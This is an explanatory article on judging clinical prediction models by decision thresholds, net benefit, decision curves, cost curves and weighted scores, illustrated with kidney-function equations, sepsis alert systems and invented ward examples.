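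The calculation also depends on calibration within each group. If a model reports half the true risk for one group, a cut-off of 5% for them and 10% for everyone else alerts all patients at the same true risk. A single cut-off of 10% would treat the groups unequally, because it would alert that group only at a true risk of 20%. A hospital should therefore compare predicted with observed risks in each group before debating cut-offs, although observed risks can also mislead if doctors have often missed the condition in one group.

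Group differences can also enter through the risk estimate, where they are harder to see. Yu and colleagues discuss the equation that estimates kidney function from creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Until 2021, guidelines recommended raising the estimate if the patient was Black. A Black patient therefore needed more creatinine in the blood than another patient of the same age and sex before their estimated kidney function was low enough to qualify for a transplant. The official cut-off was the same for everyone, but the adjustment had the effect of a separate threshold for Black patients.

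The adjustment's defenders could point out that it brought the estimates closer to measured kidney function. Its critics objected that it delayed transplants and treated race as a biological fact. A national task force recommended a new equation without race, to balance accuracy against equity. Yu and colleagues argue that considering only accuracy, or only some of the outcomes, was already a value judgment. If the difference in treatment had appeared as two transplant thresholds, it would have been easier to debate, because somebody would have had to state what benefit or harm justified it.

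## How can a model be judged when nobody agrees on the weights?

A hospital may have to choose a model before its doctors, patients and managers have agreed on a threshold, and they may never agree. If one model does more good than another at every threshold that any of them would defend, the hospital can choose that model while they continue to discuss the threshold.

Decision curve analysis is a way to judge a model when people disagree about the weights. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced it in the journal *Medical Decision Making* in 2006, and by 2019 their paper had more than 1,000 citations. However, in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019) recall speakers who showed a decision curve and then admitted that they did not understand it.

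### How to read a decision curve

The method starts from net benefit:

$$NB(t) = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

*TP* and *FP* are the numbers of true and false positives among *n* patients when staff act on everyone with a predicted risk of *t* or more. The fraction *t*/(1 − *t*) is the exchange rate at that threshold. *Implementation of a net benefit parameter in ROC curve decision thresholds*, a 2025 paper on mammography, traces the formula to Peirce in 1884, long before its use in medicine.

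For the invented ward's model at a 10% threshold, this is 0.033 − 0.077/9, the 0.024 found earlier.

A useful model has to beat two strategies that need no model. Acting on no one produces no true or false positives, so its net benefit is zero at every threshold. Acting on everyone on the ward finds all 50 cases but adds 950 false positives. Its net benefit at a 10% threshold is 0.05 − 0.95/9, or about −0.056, which means it would do more harm than good.

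A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds *t*, with one line for each model or strategy. The reader finds their own threshold on the horizontal axis and looks for the highest line at that point. The more they worry about missed cases relative to needless treatment, the lower their threshold and the further left they read.

*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that a model beats acting on no one if the share of cases among patients with an alert is above *t*, and beats acting on everyone if the share among patients without an alert is below *t*. On the invented ward, with *t* at 10%, those shares are 30% and 1.9%, so the model easily beats both alternatives.

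The same check works on an example from Vickers and colleagues. In a group of men with raised prostate-specific antigen, a blood marker, 10% have aggressive prostate cancer. A second test catches 40% of those cancers and clears 90% of the other men. Among 1,000 men it flags 130, of whom 40 (31%) have aggressive cancer, and clears 870, of whom 60 (6.9%) do. A urologist with a threshold of 5% should ignore the test and biopsy everyone, because even the men it clears have a risk above 5%. A urologist with a threshold of 10% or 20% should use it.

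Where doctors already act on everyone, Vickers and colleagues recommend reporting a model's gain as needless actions avoided. On the invented ward, at a 10% threshold, the model's advantage over acting on everyone is 0.08 true positives per patient. Multiplying this by 9 gives 0.72, which is equivalent to sparing 72 of every 100 patients a needless intervention without missing any cases.

### Choosing a model without choosing a threshold

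Suppose the ward's model, A, has two competitors, B and C. Each cell shows true positives, false positives and, in bold, net benefit in true positives per 1,000 patients.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40, 160, **31.6** | 37, 165, **28.3** | 42, 185, **32.3** |
| 10% | 33, 77, **24.4** | 29, 78, **20.3** | 33, 85, **23.6** |
| 20% | 22, 23, **16.3** | 18, 23, **12.3** | 20, 23, **14.3** |

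Model A beats model B at all three thresholds. If it also beats B at the thresholds in between, a nurse who would act at a 5% risk and a manager who would wait for 20% can both reject B, even though the manager gives a false alert almost five times as much weight as the nurse does.

Models A and C are harder to separate because their curves cross somewhere between 5% and 10%. The committee has to discuss weights, but only to decide whether its threshold is above or below the crossing. Choosing A would lose 0.7 true positives per 1,000 patients if the threshold were 5%, and choosing C would lose 2 per 1,000 if it were 20%. If C were much cheaper to run, that might decide the choice.

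Net benefit curves cross in real data too. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* compared three classifiers for opioid misuse. One had the highest net benefit at thresholds up to 15%, and another had the highest from 20% to 30%. At a 10% threshold, the net benefits of these two were 0.0480 and 0.0461, a difference of about two true positives per 1,000 people.

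Differences this small may be due to chance. Vickers and colleagues argue that this shouldn't affect the choice. If one bus route home has averaged 30 minutes and another 35, they say, a person in a hurry should take the first, whether or not the difference is statistically significant. Hoessly advises showing the uncertainty, for example with confidence bands. The bus argument is right when the choice has to be made now, but a hospital can often test both models on more patients before signing a contract, and then it matters how certain the ranking is.

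### Which thresholds to plot, and how people misread them

The range of thresholds should be chosen before anyone looks at the curve, based on the action and the people it affects. For prostate biopsy, Vickers and colleagues again set the upper limit at 20%. They consider thresholds below 2% or 3% hard to justify for that procedure, which is painful and can cause sepsis, but plausible for a skin biopsy. As a rough check, Van Calster and colleagues suggest that the range often lies below the prevalence if doctors would normally intervene without a prediction, and above it if they would normally hold back.

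*A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* (2026) does this well. It plots thresholds from 5% to 95% but specifies in advance that only 5% to 30% should be interpreted, because a positive result leads to an expert review or a tissue sample. It also states the weights that the two ends of that range imply.

Net benefit can rank two models at the same threshold but not two thresholds, because the exchange rate changes from one threshold to the other. People often mistake the curve's peak for the best threshold. *Preparing for the bedside*, a 2024 study of a model for postpartum depression, wrongly includes thresholds when it says that the "model or threshold with higher value of net benefit is considered superior". For a calibrated model, the curve never rises as the threshold increases, because a higher exchange rate lowers the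 net benefit of any set of alerts or leaves it unchanged. Its highest point is at a threshold of zero, where false positives carry no weight and the hospital acts on everyone.

Looking for the widest gap between the model and the better of the two simple strategies doesn't help either. For a calibrated model, that gap is always widest where *t* equals the prevalence, which is also the threshold that maximizes the Youden index.

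*Development and validation of prediction models for diabetic retinopathy* (2025) makes a related mistake. It defines the reasonable range of thresholds as the interval between the points where the model's line meets the lines for the two simple strategies, and then picks a cut-off with the Youden index. But that interval only shows where the model would help, and whether anyone should act at those thresholds depends on what the treatment does.

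Net benefit also depends on how common the condition is among the patients studied. *Diagnostic potential of extended inflammation parameters for sepsis identification* (2025) reports the highest net benefit at thresholds of 25% to 30%, but warns that its decision curve is inflated because 33.8% of its patients had sepsis, compared with 5% to 15% in real emergency departments. The model was also so badly calibrated that, on average, patients with higher predicted risks were slightly less likely to have sepsis. A hospital can't use this curve to choose a threshold, or even to conclude that the model is worth using.

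### Expected cost and cost curves

Computer scientists have a similar tool, the cost curve, which shows losses instead of gains. Expected cost is the share of false negatives multiplied by *B*, plus the share of false positives multiplied by *H*. The cost curves in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* plot expected cost against *H*/(*H* + *B*), which equals the threshold *t*, with *B* + *H* fixed at 2.

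At a threshold of 10%, *B* is then 1.8 and *H* is 0.2. The invented ward's model misses 17 cases and has 77 false positives per 1,000 patients, so its expected cost is 0.017 × 1.8 + 0.077 × 0.2, or 0.046. The expected cost is 0.09 for acting on no one and 0.19 for acting on everyone. Net benefit puts the three options in the same order, and *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* proves that the two measures always rank the same model best at a given threshold. A net benefit of zero means a model is no better than doing nothing, whereas an expected cost of zero means perfect prediction.

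Cost curves come in two versions. One plots the loss from taking predicted risks at face value and acting on everyone at or above *t*. The other plots the loss at whichever cut-off would have worked best for each exchange rate, which is optimistic because a hospital can't know that cut-off in advance. The gap between the two curves is the loss from poor calibration.

*Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* suggests adding the optimistic version to decision curves. On the invented ward, the software update that halved every predicted risk lowered net benefit at 10% from 24.4 to 19.4 per 1,000. The optimistic curve would still show at least 24.4, so the hospital would know to recalibrate the model rather than replace it.

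### One score for many thresholds

Sometimes a hospital has to buy one model for patients with different thresholds. If the models' net benefit curves cross, the hospital needs some way to combine net benefit across thresholds. Averaging it over the range isn't neutral, because the result depends on why the thresholds differ.

Suppose half the patients on the invented ward have a threshold of 5% and the other half 20%. The table shows the average worth of models A and C across the two thresholds, per 1,000 patients, under three assumptions. Units differ between rows, so values can be compared only within a row.

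| What is the same for every patient | Model A | Model C | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit of acting on a case (*B* = 1) | 23.9 | 23.3 | A |
| The sum of benefit and harm (*B* + *H* = 1) | 21.5 | 21.0 | A |
| The harm of acting on a non-case (*H* = 1) | 332.5 | 335 | C |

The first row averages the decision curve, which assumes that some patients have lower thresholds only because false positives hurt them less. The last row assumes that false positives are equally bad for everyone and that these patients have lower thresholds because treatment helps them more. They therefore have more at stake, so C's small advantage at a threshold of 5% outweighs its disadvantage at 20%.

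In *The continuous net benefit*, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2026) point out this hidden assumption in earlier proposals to use the area under the decision curve. They don't object to the curve itself, which people should read one threshold at a time.

The middle row is the assumption behind cost curves, and it is sometimes closer to the truth. In prostate screening, for example, an older man may have a higher threshold both because he has fewer years to gain and because a biopsy is riskier for him. But *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* finds little reason to expect *B* to fall by exactly as much as *H* rises.

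**Continuous net benefit** asks the analyst to state the stakes as well as the thresholds. With *TP* and *FP* as shares of all patients, Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues calculate

$$NB_{cont} = \int_0^1 \omega(t)\left(\frac{TP(t)}{t} - \frac{FP(t)}{1-t}\right)dt$$

When patients have different thresholds, the weight ω(*t*) is the share of patients with threshold *t*, multiplied by *BH*/(*B* + *H*) for those patients. *BH*/(*B* + *H*) is close to the smaller of *B* and *H*. By one suggested estimate for preventing heart disease, acting on a case might gain 5 to 15 QALYs (*B*) and acting on a non-case might lose 0.1 to 1 (*H*), so the harm largely determines the weight.

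They argue for including the stakes by imagining a population with two equal groups. Treatment hardly matters either way for the first group, whose threshold is 10%, but it is a matter of life and death for the second, whose threshold is 11%. Averaging the two net benefits equally would give trivial decisions as much weight as life-and-death ones.

The same logic applies when one prediction guides several treatments. If a lifestyle programme prevents half as many heart attacks and strokes as statins do, its net benefit should count half as much in the total.

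This is the most transparent of the summary scores, but it needs the most information. A committee has to estimate the sizes of both *H* and *B*, and how they vary among patients, even if it couldn't agree on their ratio. In an earlier version of the paper, Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues (2024) chose the weights for one example after talking to a clinician, and put them on thresholds just below 10%. The score also assumes that the model works equally well for patients with different thresholds. If older men have higher thresholds and the model predicts cancer less accurately in them, the score will be wrong.

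**The weighted Brier score** builds on the Brier score, a common measure of accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, counted as 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024) use a known result in *Weighted Brier Score* to show that, apart from a factor of two, the Brier score is the expected loss averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with every threshold counting equally. Half of the weight therefore falls on thresholds above 50%, which suit only the few medical decisions where treating a healthy person is worse than missing a sick one.

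Zhu and colleagues replace the Brier score's equal weighting of thresholds with a curve that reflects the thresholds people actually have. One of their suggestions, a Beta(2, 8) distribution, peaks at 12.5% and puts only about 2% of its weight above 50%. In a simulation, two models had the same Brier score (0.078) and ranked patients equally well, but at a threshold of 30% their net benefits were 0.327 and 0.384. A Brier score weighted towards low thresholds clearly distinguished them.

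The weighted score also reflected a fault that net benefit at 30% did not. A third model made every risk more extreme, raising those above 30% and lowering those below. No patient crossed the threshold, so net benefit stayed at 0.384, but the weighted score got slightly worse. This fault matters if patients will use different thresholds, but it changes no decisions if everyone uses 30%.

If the weights describe only how common each threshold is, the score assumes, as cost curves do, that *B* + *H* is the same for everyone. To obtain the weights, Zhu and colleagues suggest showing doctors a set of patients with their estimated risks and recording whom they would treat. This faces the earlier objection that a model's standards shouldn't simply copy current practice.

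**The applicability area**, which Liu, Wei and Lehmann (2023) propose in *Applicability Area*, deals with uncertainty about the prevalence rather than the weights. It fixes the ratio of *B* to *H* and, for each cut-off, finds the range of prevalences at which using the model beats both acting on everyone and acting on no one. It then adds up the widths of these ranges over all cut-offs.

On the invented ward, the 10% cut-off has a sensitivity of 66% and a specificity of 92%. With *B* at 9 and *H* at 1, the model is worth using if between 1.3% and 23% of patients are cases. Below that range, staff should act on no one, and above it they should act on everyone. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity don't change with prevalence, but they often do.

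Liu and colleagues tested 40 models on each of three medical datasets. In the diabetes data, the model with the largest applicability area ranked only 23rd by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients. The 40 models used different ratios of *B* to *H*, which weakens this comparison. Logistic regression, a standard statistical method, kept an AUC of 0.835 while its applicability area fell from 0.252 at a ratio of 1 to 0.025 at a ratio of 5 and zero at 10.

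The zero is odd because, if running a model costs nothing, any cut-off that does better than chance is useful at some prevalence. The zero has to come from something other than accuracy, perhaps a charge for using the model.

The applicability area could help a hospital judge whether a model developed elsewhere might suit its patients, but it can't settle a dispute about weights because it uses one exchange rate for everybody. Liu and colleagues see it as a first screen, followed by decision curves to check local thresholds.

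### Three objections to net benefit

Critics can object that *t* has two uses. *Decision curve analysis*, a 2023 paper on the method's statistics, explains that *t* is the cut-off for counting someone as positive and also determines the weight of a false positive. A hospital might want to set these separately, perhaps because it believes in an exchange rate of 1/19 but uses a 10% cut-off to limit the number of alerts.

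It can do so by putting the two numbers into the formula separately. The invented ward would then have a net benefit of 28.9 per 1,000, compared with 31.6 at a 5% cut-off. Using one number for both is a good default because it tests the model as a doctor would use it, taking the predicted risk at face value. If the predicted risks are miscalibrated, as they were after the software update halved them, net benefit falls but AUC does not change.

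A second complaint is that net benefit, like the threshold, doesn't show how much is at stake. The 24.4 true positives per 1,000 patients on the invented ward are worth about 12 years of healthy life if acting on a case gains half a year, but only about three months if it gains 0.01 of a year. The hospital should therefore multiply net benefit by *B* before comparing it with the running costs.

Vickers and colleagues describe another way to include the burden of a model, by asking how many patients a doctor would put through a perfect test to find one case. If the answer is 200, the doctor subtracts 1/200, or 5 per 1,000, which lowers the ward's 24.4 to 19.4. The deduction should be close to zero for a model that only reads existing records, but it could cancel the benefit of one that needs an invasive test.

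Very different alert systems can also have equal net benefits, as Hoessly notes. At a 10% threshold, a model with 25 true positives and 5 false positives has the same net benefit as the ward's model with 33 and 77, but it sends 30 alerts instead of 110. By the exchange rate at this threshold, eight more cases found exactly offset 72 more false alerts, but staff on a short-staffed ward may disagree. Reports should always give the numbers of true and false positives next to the net benefit.

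The third objection, and the hardest to answer, is that the formula assumes every alert leads to action. If clinicians ignored a random fifth of all alerts, every model would lose a fifth of its net benefit and the ranking would stay the same. But if they ignore a larger share of alerts when they get too many, or run out of time to respond, the model with 30 alerts could do far more good than the one with 110. A decision curve can't show this without information about how people respond. It is a sound way to discard models whose predictions could not help at any reasonable threshold, but it doesn't show that the others will help.

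### Training a model on net benefit

Developers usually fit a model by maximizing its likelihood, which rewards accurate probabilities at every level of risk, and calculate net benefit only afterwards. Vickers, Hollingsworth and colleagues (2025), in *Net benefit as an objective function during development of machine learning algorithms*, propose using net benefit during training instead. They present this as a hypothesis, with "some preliminary evidence", and ask for research into when it would help.

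Fitting a model by maximizing net benefit rather than likelihood makes most sense when the model is too simple for the data. If risk rises slowly at first and then steeply, a straight line can't fit both parts. Maximizing likelihood gives a compromise between them, while maximizing net benefit at a 10% risk threshold would fit the part near 10%, with larger errors elsewhere.

Gorgels, Barreñada and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Optimizing for the decision not the prediction*. Net benefit is hard to optimize because it changes only when a patient's predicted risk crosses the threshold, so a small adjustment to the model usually doesn't affect it. The researchers started from a model fitted in the usual way, replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth slope, and made the slope steeper during training.

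They first predicted heart disease over 15 years in 3,781 people from the Framingham study. Training on net benefit did not help. For logistic regression at thresholds around 10%, it lowered net benefit from 0.0967 to 0.0948.

They then used 44 public datasets, most of them with two thresholds, and left out comparisons where both versions of logistic regression were nearly useless or nearly perfect. They divided net benefit by prevalence, so that a perfect model scores 1. Retraining raised logistic regression's score from 0.567 to 0.577, and the confidence interval for the gain just included zero. Retraining did not improve more flexible methods. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, scored 0.675 with ordinary training, so switching to it gained about 11 times as much as retraining logistic regression. The gain for logistic regression disappeared with smaller training sets.

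Logistic regression tended to gain most on datasets where XGBoost beat it by a wide margin, as the hypothesis predicts for models that are too simple. This may also be why Karapanagiotis and colleagues got better decisions by focusing on patients near the threshold. But the datasets were not a medical collection, and many hospitals can improve as much or more by using a more flexible model.

Some hospitals, though, want a simple model, such as a score that a nurse can add up by hand. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (Chi and Birbil, 2026) presents a method that assigns a small whole number of points to each predictor, choosing the points that maximize a weighted sum of net benefits over several thresholds. On eight public datasets and a large credit dataset, it achieved high net benefit while staying competitive on ranking and calibration.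 Someone still has to choose a weight for each threshold, and adding up net benefits again assumes that a true positive is worth the same at every threshold.

Training a model on net benefit also makes it harder to change the threshold later. A hospital with a well-calibrated ordinary model can lower its threshold from 10% to 5% after a debate about values and keep the same predictions. If it trained the model only to make good decisions at 10%, the predictions near 5% may be poor, and the hospital may have to retrain the model.

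## Can one weight fit every case in a category?

Net benefit gives every true positive the same value, although an alert six hours before a patient collapses is worth more than one that arrives at the same time as the resuscitation team. A single *B* can still lead to the right threshold if it is the average benefit among the cases at that level of risk. If half of those cases gain 18 from an alert and the other half gain nothing, the hospital can use 9 for all of them.

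An average weight can favor the wrong model when two models catch different cases. At a 10% threshold, the invented ward's model finds 33 cases and has 77 false positives. Suppose staff had already noticed 13 of those 33 patients. A rival model also has 77 false positives and finds only 28 cases, but staff had overlooked all 28. At an exchange rate of 1/9, the ward's model is worth 24.4 true positives and the rival 19.4. If alerts about patients whom staff have already noticed are worth nothing, the ward's model drops to 11.4, and the rival is much better.

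### Sepsis alarms, hour by hour

In 2019, the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge, an annual competition for medical software, made its weights depend on timing. As Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2019) explain in *Early Prediction of Sepsis from Clinical Data*, the organizers gave entrants hourly records of 40,336 intensive care patients from two American hospital systems. Entrants wrote software to determine, for every hour of a patient's stay, whether to raise an alarm for sepsis. The organizers then tested the software on hidden records from the same two systems and from a third system that entrants had no data from.

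Each hour's score depends on whether the model raises an alarm and on whether and when the patient develops sepsis. If the patient never develops it, an hour with an alarm scores −0.05 and an hour without one scores 0. If the patient does, an alarm more than 12 hours before onset also scores −0.05. The score for an alarm rises from 0 at 12 hours before onset to a maximum of 1 at six hours before, then falls back to 0 at three hours after. The score for an hour without an alarm is 0 until six hours before onset, then falls each hour to −2 at three hours after.

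*H* is therefore always 0.05, while *B*, the score for an alarm minus the score for silence, depends on the hour. The table applies the threshold formula to several hours. The last column repeats the calculation for a hospital that would set the penalty for an hour of false alarm at 0.2.

| Time relative to onset | Alarm | Silence | *B* | Threshold | Threshold if *H* is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
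| 9 hours before | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 9.1% | 29% |
| 6 hours before | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.8% | 17% |
| 3 hours before | 0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 3.6% | 13% |
| Onset | 0.33 | −1.33 | 1.67 | 2.9% | 11% |
| 3 hours after | 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 2.4% | 9% |

An alarm scores highest six hours before onset, but the difference in score between an alarm and no alarm is largest three hours after onset. Six hours before onset, an hour without an alarm carries no penalty because the model can still raise one in the next hour.

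Hospitals couldn't use these thresholds directly, because nobody knows at the time how far away onset is. They would have to base a threshold on the average *B*. If a patient who develops sepsis is equally likely to be at any hour from six before onset to three after, the average *B* is 1.5 and the threshold is 3.2%. If the range starts 11 hours before onset, the average falls to 1.17 and the threshold rises to 4.1%.

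The organizers' reasons for the weights are clinical but general. Reyna and colleagues cite a study of septic shock in which each hour of delay was associated with a rise in mortality of 3.6% to 9.9%. They consider very early alarms implausible or unhelpful, and they argue that false alarms tire staff, encourage overuse of antibiotics and draw attention away from other patients. These reasons support the direction of each weight but don't justify the specific values of 1, 2 and 0.05. Reyna and colleagues say that a hospital can substitute its own values, and the last column of the table shows how much that could matter.

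Scoring by the hour also penalizes a model for not repeating an alarm. For a patient whose record covers the whole period, an alarm in every hour from 11 before onset to three after scores 7.5 points, while no alarm at all scores −10, a difference of 17.5. A single alarm six hours before onset scores 1 − 10 = −9, only one point better than no alarm. Yet a doctor might have started antibiotics on seeing that one alarm, and further alarms would then not have helped the patient.

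### What the competition's weights rewarded

Reyna and colleagues scaled the totals so that a model that never alerts scores 0 and one that makes the best possible predictions scores 1. The winner, out of 853 entries from 104 teams, scored 0.360. It did about equally well on hidden patients from the two hospital systems that had supplied training data (0.433 and 0.434), but scored −0.123 at the third. The other four leading teams also had negative scores there, from −0.042 to −0.156, so by the competition's weights all five models did worse at that hospital than never alerting.

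The entries' ability to rank patients seems to have carried over to the third hospital system better than their alarms did. Entries with a high AUC at one of the familiar systems also tended to have a high AUC at the third, with a rank correlation of about 0.94, but the correlation for the competition's score was close to zero. Cut-offs that no longer matched the patients' true risks would explain this, since at thresholds of 3% or 4% a small error in the predictions can change many alarms. Reyna and Clifford (2020), in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, found that the entries' predictions were especially similar at the third hospital because many entries made the same mistakes. Combining entries by vote still improved on the individual entries there.

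Hammoud, Ramakrishnan and Henry (2019), whose team came sixth, looked at how their alarms would have appeared to staff. In *Early Prediction of Sepsis Using Gradient Boosting Decision Trees*, they first proved that maximizing the total score is the same as minimizing errors when each hour is weighted by the difference between its two possible scores. These differences are *B* and *H* again, set separately for each hour. They trained their model on those weights and chose the cut-off with the highest score.

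Among patients held back from training, 45.1% of those without sepsis set off the alarm at some point. For the septic patients whom the model caught, the first alarm came a median of 27 hours before onset, although the organizers had meant to discourage alarms more than 12 hours ahead. Hammoud and colleagues attribute this to the weights. An hour at onset counts 33 times as much as an hour more than 12 hours before it, so a model gains by sounding the alarm far too soon if that makes it slightly more likely to be sounding at onset. Sounding it 15 hours too early loses 0.75 points, compared with the 17.5 at stake.

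The data also contributed to the early alarms. Of 407 septic patients with long enough records, 283 had a higher predicted risk 15 hours before onset than at onset. With these predictions, no cut-off would have delayed most of the alarms until the hours that earned points. A good total score doesn't guarantee good timing, so a hospital that includes timing in its weights should check when the first alert reaches staff.

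### Patients whom doctors already suspect

The competition dated onset from the first sign of organ failure or from when doctors ordered blood cultures or antibiotics, whichever came first. So a doctor may already have started treatment in the hours after onset, when the penalty for not raising an alert was largest. An entry could lose 2 points for not flagging a patient whose condition the staff already knew about.

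Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of a model's apparent accuracy comes from such patients. They tested a sepsis model from Epic, whose record software many American hospitals use, on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital. Sepsis occurred in 3,766 of them (4.9%). The researchers took an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a blood lactate test as a sign that doctors already suspected sepsis. In 85% of the septic stays, doctors placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

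| Predictions included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first order as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The bottom row shows that the alerts also add nothing at this cut-off, whatever the exchange rate. About 5% of patients developed sepsis whether or not they had an alert, so a hospital should act on everybody if its threshold is below 5% and on nobody if it is above 5%.

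The restriction may be too strict. Doctors order lactate tests for several reasons, and an alert that arrives after the test but before the antibiotics could still save time. When Kamran and colleagues excluded only the predictions that followed an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55, which is poor but better than chance.

Predicting sepsis earlier is also harder for any model, because the patient's record contains less information. A simple comparison model that used no information about doctors' orders fell from 0.60 to 0.51 under the same restriction. The Epic model fell further, so it probably relied on doctors' suspicions, but much of its loss came from the harder task. The study also covers only one hospital and an early version of the model.

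A hospital can discount these alerts instead of discarding them. If it values an alert after the first order at a fifth of one before it, the alerts on the invented ward, with 13 of the 33 cases already under suspicion, would be worth 20 + 2.6 − 8.6 = 14 true positives. The discount stands in for the response lift, which is how much more likely staff are to act because of the alert, and which a hospital could measure. *H* may need a discount too. If a doctor has already prescribed antibiotics to a patient who turns out not to have sepsis, an alert about that patient wastes a moment's attention but doesn't cause the prescription.

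The discount is sometimes unnecessary because the patient's record shows whether treatment has started. If a patient is already on antibiotics for suspected sepsis, the software can withhold an alert that would only suggest antibiotics. The average benefit of the remaining alerts then rises, which justifies a lower threshold for patients who are not yet being treated.

### One patient, many alerts

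A model that recalculates risk every hour may flag the same patient many times before a single event. *Novel Techniques to Assess Predictive Systems and Reduce Their Alarm Burden* lists repeated predictions as a common reason the usual measures of accuracy mislead. In an invented example, a model flags one patient in each of the ten hours before sepsis begins, and flags another, who never develops sepsis, for five hours in a row. Counting every flag gives ten true positives and five false positives, while counting patients gives one of each.

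| What counts | True positives | False positives | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hourly flag, at any time before onset | 10 | 5 | 67% |
| Each hourly flag, true only in the last six hours | 6 | 9 | 40% |
| Each alert sent, if every alert silences the next four hours | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Each patient | 1 | 1 | 50% |

In the third row, the septic patient sets off one alert ten hours before onset, which is too early to count as true, and a second alert five hours before onset. The positive predictive value halves between the first row and the third, even though the model and the patients are the same in every row.

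The gap can be just as large on real patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model on 31,951 hospital stays, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. When they used each patient's highest score before onset, the AUC was 0.86 and the positive predictive value was 14.5%. When they judged each prediction separately, the figures fell to 0.62 and 4%. The lower figures apply to a nurse deciding whether to go to a bedside now, because she can't wait to see which score will be the patient's highest.

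Tuttle and colleagues also simulated a system that stays silent for eight hours after an alert. A prediction counted as correct if sepsis followed within eight hours. In one of their examples, sepsis begins ten hours after an alert. The alert counts as a false positive because it came too early, and a silenced prediction six hours later counts as a false negative, even though staff were warned that day. Counted this way, average sensitivity was 7% and the AUC fell to 0.53.

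Most of the alerts in that simulation came at the first check, two hours after admission, when 13.6% of patients triggered an alert. Those alerts caught 200 of the 342 patients who were about to develop sepsis. At seven later checks, half a day apart, the system caught 9 of 117. When most of a model's alerts come in the first two hours, they are often about patients whom staff are examining anyway.

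Scoring by patient doesn't always raise a model's AUC. Lichtner and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, applied a model trained on American patients to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. The AUC was about the same whether they used each patient's highest score or every hourly score. Patients without sepsis had more hours on record before the end of the comparison, and so more chances of a high score by luck, which lowered the patient-level AUC. When the researchers compared the two groups over similar lengths of time, the patient-level AUC rose by 0.08. A hospital comparing two suppliers' published AUCs should first find out how each supplier calculated its figure.

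Silencing repeat alarms cuts the workload. With a cut-off that caught 80% of the hours just before sepsis, the Berlin patients who never developed it set off 0.55 alarms an hour each. A four-hour silence after each alarm reduced that to 0.14. For 20 such patients, alarms would fall from 11 an hour to about 3. But alarms for septic patients fell in nearly the same proportion, from 0.74 to 0.18 an hour, so an individual alarm was no more likely to be right.

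The sensible weighting credits *B* once per event, to the first alert that arrives in time to help, and subtracts a penalty for every interruption. A second alert gets some credit only if staff missed or dismissed the first. If every hourly flag counted as a full true positive, a model that flagged the same event ten times would look ten times as valuable as one that flagged it once.

### Patients whom treatment cannot help

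Even an early alert about a patient nobody had noticed is worth nothing if the action it prompts makes no difference. Suppose that two patients each have a 40% risk of dying without intensive care. Intensive care would reduce the first patient's risk to 10% and the second's to 38%, but it is so unpleasant that either patient would accept a 3-point higher risk of death to avoid it. After subtracting those 3 points, transferring the first patient to intensive care has a net benefit equivalent to a 27-point reduction in risk, while transferring the second has a net harm equivalent to a 1-point increase. A model that predicts death without intensive care gives both patients the same score, and if both would die without it, both alerts are true positives.

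The decision is better based on two predictions for each patient, one with the action and one without. Before anyone acts, each patient belongs to one of four groups.

| | Would die without the action | Would survive without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Would survive with the action** | Saved by it | Safe either way |
| **Would die with the action** | Beyond its help | Killed by it |

The cases are the patients in the left-hand column, and *B* is an average over those the action would save and those it can't help. If the action would save half of the cases on one ward and a tenth on another, *B* differs about fivefold between the wards, and the same threshold can't suit both. Patients whom one action can't help may still benefit from another, such as palliative care.

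If the hospital cares only about how many patients die, it doesn't need to know which group each patient is in. A randomized trial gives the death rates with and without the action, and the difference is the net number of lives saved per patient. The trial can do the same for any subgroup that is large enough.

### Deaths caused and deaths not prevented

Many people think that killing a patient who would have lived is worse than failing to save one who would have died, and "first, do no harm" is often understood that way. *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2024) studies weights that express this view. These weights depend on what would happen to the same patient under each choice, but we can observe only one of the two outcomes.

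Suppose that in a trial, 10 in 100 patients die without an operation and 6 in 100 die with it. The operation may have saved 4 patients and killed none, or saved 10 and killed 6, or anything in between. Every row below is consistent with these results.

| Killed by the operation | Saved by it | Worth if both count equally | Worth if a death caused counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
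| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 | 10 | 4 | −2 |

With equal weights, the operation is worth 4 lives per 100 patients whichever row is true. If deaths caused count double, it could be worth anything from 4 to −2, so the trial can't show whether the hospital should offer it. A larger trial would measure the 10 and the 6 more precisely but still couldn't show which row is true.

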